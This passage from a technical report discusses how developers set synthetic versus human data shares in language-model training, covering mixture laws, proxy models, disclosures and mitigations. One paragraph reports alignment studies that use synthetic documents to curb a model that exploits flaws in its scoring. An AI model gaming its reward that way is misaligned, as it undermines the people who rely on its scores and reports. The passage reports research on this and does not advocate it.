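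The fit is weak evidence of how domains help one another. Li and colleagues held the amount of other data constant while varying one domain, so their runs cannot determine *k* and α separately. With the values they report for a three-billion-parameter Llama model, 1.32 million tokens of maths and code count as only about 340 tokens of general instructions. The accurate predictions therefore probably come from each domain's own curve.

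Lower loss did not always mean better benchmark scores. Reweighting the Tulu 3 fine-tuning set raised the average benchmark score of Llama 3.1 70B from 61.1 to 63.8, but that of the 8B model only from 50.1 to 50.4. On another collection, Orca, the mixtures with lower loss did no better on benchmarks.

Li and colleagues' domains were skills and collections, but a developer could treat human and synthetic answers to the same task as two domains. The formula would then miss some of the harm this report's procedure is meant to limit, because it assumes that extra data from one domain never directly damages another and does not measure diversity. A developer could sensibly use it to predict which shares will reach the target score, then train and fully test models at those shares only.

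### Small proxy models

Developers can also save money by testing mixtures on a smaller model, called a proxy. In *Ruyi2 Technical Report*, Song, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe doing this for a family of models with up to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on different mixtures, fitted smooth curves (splines) to the effect of each category of data, and used the curves to set the proportions.

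A smaller proxy model is misleading when the larger model can use data that the smaller one cannot, or will train for much longer. In *Optimsyn* (2026), a fine-tuned 8B model did best on most benchmarks with 25,000 to 30,000 synthetic examples, and 40,000 brought little benefit or a slight decline. A 14B model did best overall with 40,000, so a developer who used the 8B model as a proxy would have stopped adding examples too early.

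In pretraining, the best data mix also changes with model size. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) found that the best synthetic share rose from about 12.5% for a 3B model to about 25% for a 6B model. In *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026), larger models did best with more knowledge data and less maths and code.

The K2-Horizon developers report a complete reversal. They compared a pretraining mixture heavy in web text with one that had more instruction-style data, and averaged the scores on 13 benchmarks:

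| Mixture | Measured, 1.5B parameters | Predicted, 3.6B | Predicted, 31.2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy in web text | 36.6 | 51.8 | 57.4 |
| Heavy in instruction-style data | 40.5 | 49.6 | 55.1 |

They based the predictions on 33 small models per mixture and chose the web-heavy mixture. They did not train the large models on both mixtures, so the reversal is a prediction. Training length may explain it better than model size, because the order had already reversed at 3.6B parameters and the predictions assume 20 trillion tokens.

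Proxy models can work well when they are closer in size to the target model. In *MergeMix* (2026), a mixture chosen with an 8B model beat a hand-tuned one on a 16B model. *Olmix* (2026) found that rankings of pretraining mixtures from models with as few as 15 million parameters had a rank correlation above 0.89 with those from a 1B model. For models with one million parameters, the correlation was 0.73.

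The learning rate can also change the ranking. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, approximate the effect of one training step of size η on the validation loss as:

$$\Delta L \approx -a\,\eta + b\,\eta^2$$

*a* measures how well the training data points the model towards lower validation loss, and *b* depends on the curvature of the loss. In an invented example, one dataset has *a* = 10 and *b* = 50, and another has *a* = 8 and *b* = 20. At η = 0.01, the first lowers the loss more (by 0.095 compared with 0.078), but at η = 0.1 the second does (by 0.6 compared with 0.5).

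Wang and colleagues recommend training proxies at a very low learning rate, where the first term dominates. Across 23 pretraining datasets, this raised the rank correlation between a small proxy and a separately tuned 1B model to over 0.95. It is not yet known whether it works as well for fine-tuning. A developer can guard against a misleading proxy by training the full-sized model on the chosen share and on the shares just above and below it.

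### What developers disclose

Open reports usually break down fine-tuning data by skill or source, so readers can't tell how much of it people wrote. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists more than seven million examples, 2% of which are answers that GPT-OSS-120B generated with little reasoning, but that figure covers only one style of answer and isn't the total synthetic share. For K2-Horizon's fine-tuning, the main teacher models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. The developers first trained on all the teachers' attempts, right or wrong, then trained again on the correct ones while lowering the learning rate.

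The Olmo 3 developers also published tests of individual sources. They started with 100,000 reasoning examples and added up to 100,000 from one category at a time:

| Training set | Average of nine benchmarks | Following instructions (IFEval) | Programming (HumanEval+) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting set | 39.2 | 35.7 | 35.4 |
| Plus instructions written for varied personas | 45.9 | 70.4 | 25.0 |
| Plus conversations from WildChat and OpenAssistant | 44.2 | 48.8 | 28.7 |
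| Plus checked answers from SYNTHETIC-2 | 47.3 | 53.4 | 39.6 |

The persona data nearly doubled the instruction-following score, but the programming score fell by ten points. The developers included at least part of every category because each helped on at least one benchmark. A limit on losses in general capability might have led them to use less persona data or to pair it with more programming examples. Adding data also enlarged the training sets, so the gains do not measure the value of the sources alone.

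*Beam Model Technical Report* describes a similar test for midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The test trained small models on 50% established data and 50% data from the new source. This high share makes the new source's effects easier to see, but the test does not show how much of the source to use.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), also on midtraining, compared real web text, synthetic questions and answers based on that text, and a combination of the two. The average scores were 44.0, 44.1 and 43.9. The developers chose the real text because it did slightly better on knowledge and maths. This is close to the smallest-sufficient-share rule, since that part of the training mixture needed no synthetic data.

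In *HSS-Synth*, gains in knowledge levelled off at about 10% of one synthetic dataset (about 23,000 examples), human preference at 20% and instruction-following at 33%. These percentages show how many synthetic examples were enough, but not what share of a mixed set should be synthetic.

Alignment researchers use synthetic documents to change a model's behaviour, as in *Teaching Claude Why*. They often mix these documents with ordinary text so that the model does not train only on an artificial style. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), documents about misaligned AI made up 1% of one model's pretraining data. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used 50% ordinary text by default and also tried 90% and 99%. It reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used 99% ordinary text for one set of documents.

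The synthetic documents in *Shallow Beliefs* were meant to stop a model that learns to exploit flaws in its scoring from misbehaving more widely. Misalignment was higher with them than without them, and diluting them raised it slightly further. Dilution reduced the number of synthetic documents from about 56,000 to 1,500, while the total number of documents stayed between about 113,000 and 150,000.

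Later training can also weaken the effect of such documents. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes some studies in which the effects lasted through reinforcement learning and another in which they tended to disappear after training on reasoning.

### Starting from synthetic data instead

Many teams instead start with mostly synthetic answers and look for the smallest human portion that still helps. The same three limits apply, but the ladder varies the number of human examples.

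Banerjee and colleagues found that, with budgets of up to $1,000, synthetic data matched or beat every human source they tested at the same cost. $1,000 buys only 769 human examples at $1.30 each. Most of the gain from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars, after which performance levelled off or fell. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models overtook the best synthetic result on helpfulness, but none did on summarisation.

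The price gap depends heavily on the cost of checking. Of the $1,068 spent on the synthetic helpfulness data, $1,053 went to having a model judge pairs of answers, with 32 votes per pair. Generating the conversations cost less than $16, or about 0.015 cents per example. The gap may therefore be much larger than the usual 65 to 130 times for a developer who needs only answers for SFT and has a cheap automatic check.

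When adding synthetic data stops helping, its low price is no reason to buy more, and the choice depends on whether the developer can afford enough human data to make a difference. Suppose a team has 10,000 synthetic examples, which cost $100 to $200. Adding 125, 250 or 500 human examples at $1.30 each would cost about $163, $325 or $650. In the question-answering experiments by Ashok and May, the first 125 human examples often brought most of the benefit. If a specialist charges $50 per example, 125 examples cost $6,250, and improving the automatic checks may be a better use of the money.

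Adding human data doesn't always help, though. Banerjee and colleagues spent $13,000 on mixtures, 95% to 99% of it on human data. On summarisation, Llama fine-tuned on these mixtures won 52–56% of comparisons, against 59% with the best human set and 72% with the best synthetic one. The researchers did not test a small human set chosen to fill particular gaps, but they suggest this as future work.

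In *MolmoWeb* (2026), which trains a model to use websites, adding human demonstrations to synthetic ones brought limited and inconsistent gains. Only the human demonstrations included scrolling within one part of a page. A model trained only on human data learned to do this, but a model trained on both kinds almost always scrolled the whole page. A small share of human data can therefore fail to teach a skill when the synthetic majority shows a different behaviour.

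Starting from human data makes most sense when the developer already has plenty of it, since using it adds almost no cost. It is also safer when answers are hard to check or should reflect many people's views. Starting from synthetic data suits tasks with reliable checks and a strong teacher model, especially when human examples are scarce or expensive.

A developer who starts from synthetic data must also decide what to generate. Scale AI's *Balancing Cost and Effectiveness of Synthetic Data Generation Strategies for Fine-Tuning LLMs* found that generating new answers to existing questions worked best when the budget allowed few teacher queries per existing question, but generating new questions was better when it allowed many.

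### Other ways to limit the damage

Reducing the synthetic share is one way to protect general capability, but it can reduce performance on the target task. Changing the training procedure may do so with a smaller loss.

The learning rate is the easiest setting to try first because changing it requires no new data. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, a much lower rate prevented most of the forgetting without hurting the target task. If the rate is too high during a ladder run, the developer would mistakenly attribute the resulting damage to the data, so they should tune the rate before choosing a synthetic share.

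**Fewer epochs.** The Olmo 3 developers trained for two epochs, or passes through the training set, to avoid overfitting. Repeating only part of a training set can also hurt performance. Li and colleagues' reweighted Tulu 3 mixture repeated its instruction-following examples several times, and Llama 3.1 70B's IFEval score fell from 65.3 to 51.2. They suggest replacing the repeats with new synthetic examples, so a higher synthetic share may sometimes be safer than more repetition.

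Banerjee and colleagues also found that answers stopping mid-sentence are an easily measured warning sign of overtraining. As the synthetic budget for one Olmo model rose to $1,000, the share of such answers rose from 5.5% to 17.5%, and the model's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4%. A sharp rise in this share is a reason to run the full tests, though further training may still do harm even if the share stays steady.

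**Replay** mixes general examples into the specialised training to help the model keep its other skills. Song and colleagues added general instructions at a fixed ratio in the second stage of Ruyi2's fine-tuning. Replay need not weaken the target skill. In a medical test by Li and colleagues, training on a set with 67.7% general instructions gave 76.8% accuracy, compared with 76.4% for a purely medical set of the same size. The difference is too small to show an advantage, and they did not test whether the model kept its general skills. The answers to the general instructions came from GPT-4, so replay can raise the synthetic share.

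**LoRA.** Low-rank adaptation keeps the original weights *W* fixed and learns a small correction, the product of two narrow matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

LoRA at rank 16 trains about 131,000 numbers for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, instead of 16.8 million. This limits how training can change the model, but it doesn't rule out harm. Banerjee and colleagues used this rank throughout, and a few hundred human examples still halved Qwen's win rate on summaries. They did not compare LoRA with training all the weights, which might have done more damage.

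These results come from separate experiments, so they do not show which method protects general capability best. They also do not show that any of the methods preserves diversity. In the invented ladder, a lower learning rate or some replay might bring the general loss at 20% within the limit, but the developer would still have to stay at 10% unless the change also raised the number of distinct answers from 2.8 to 3.0.
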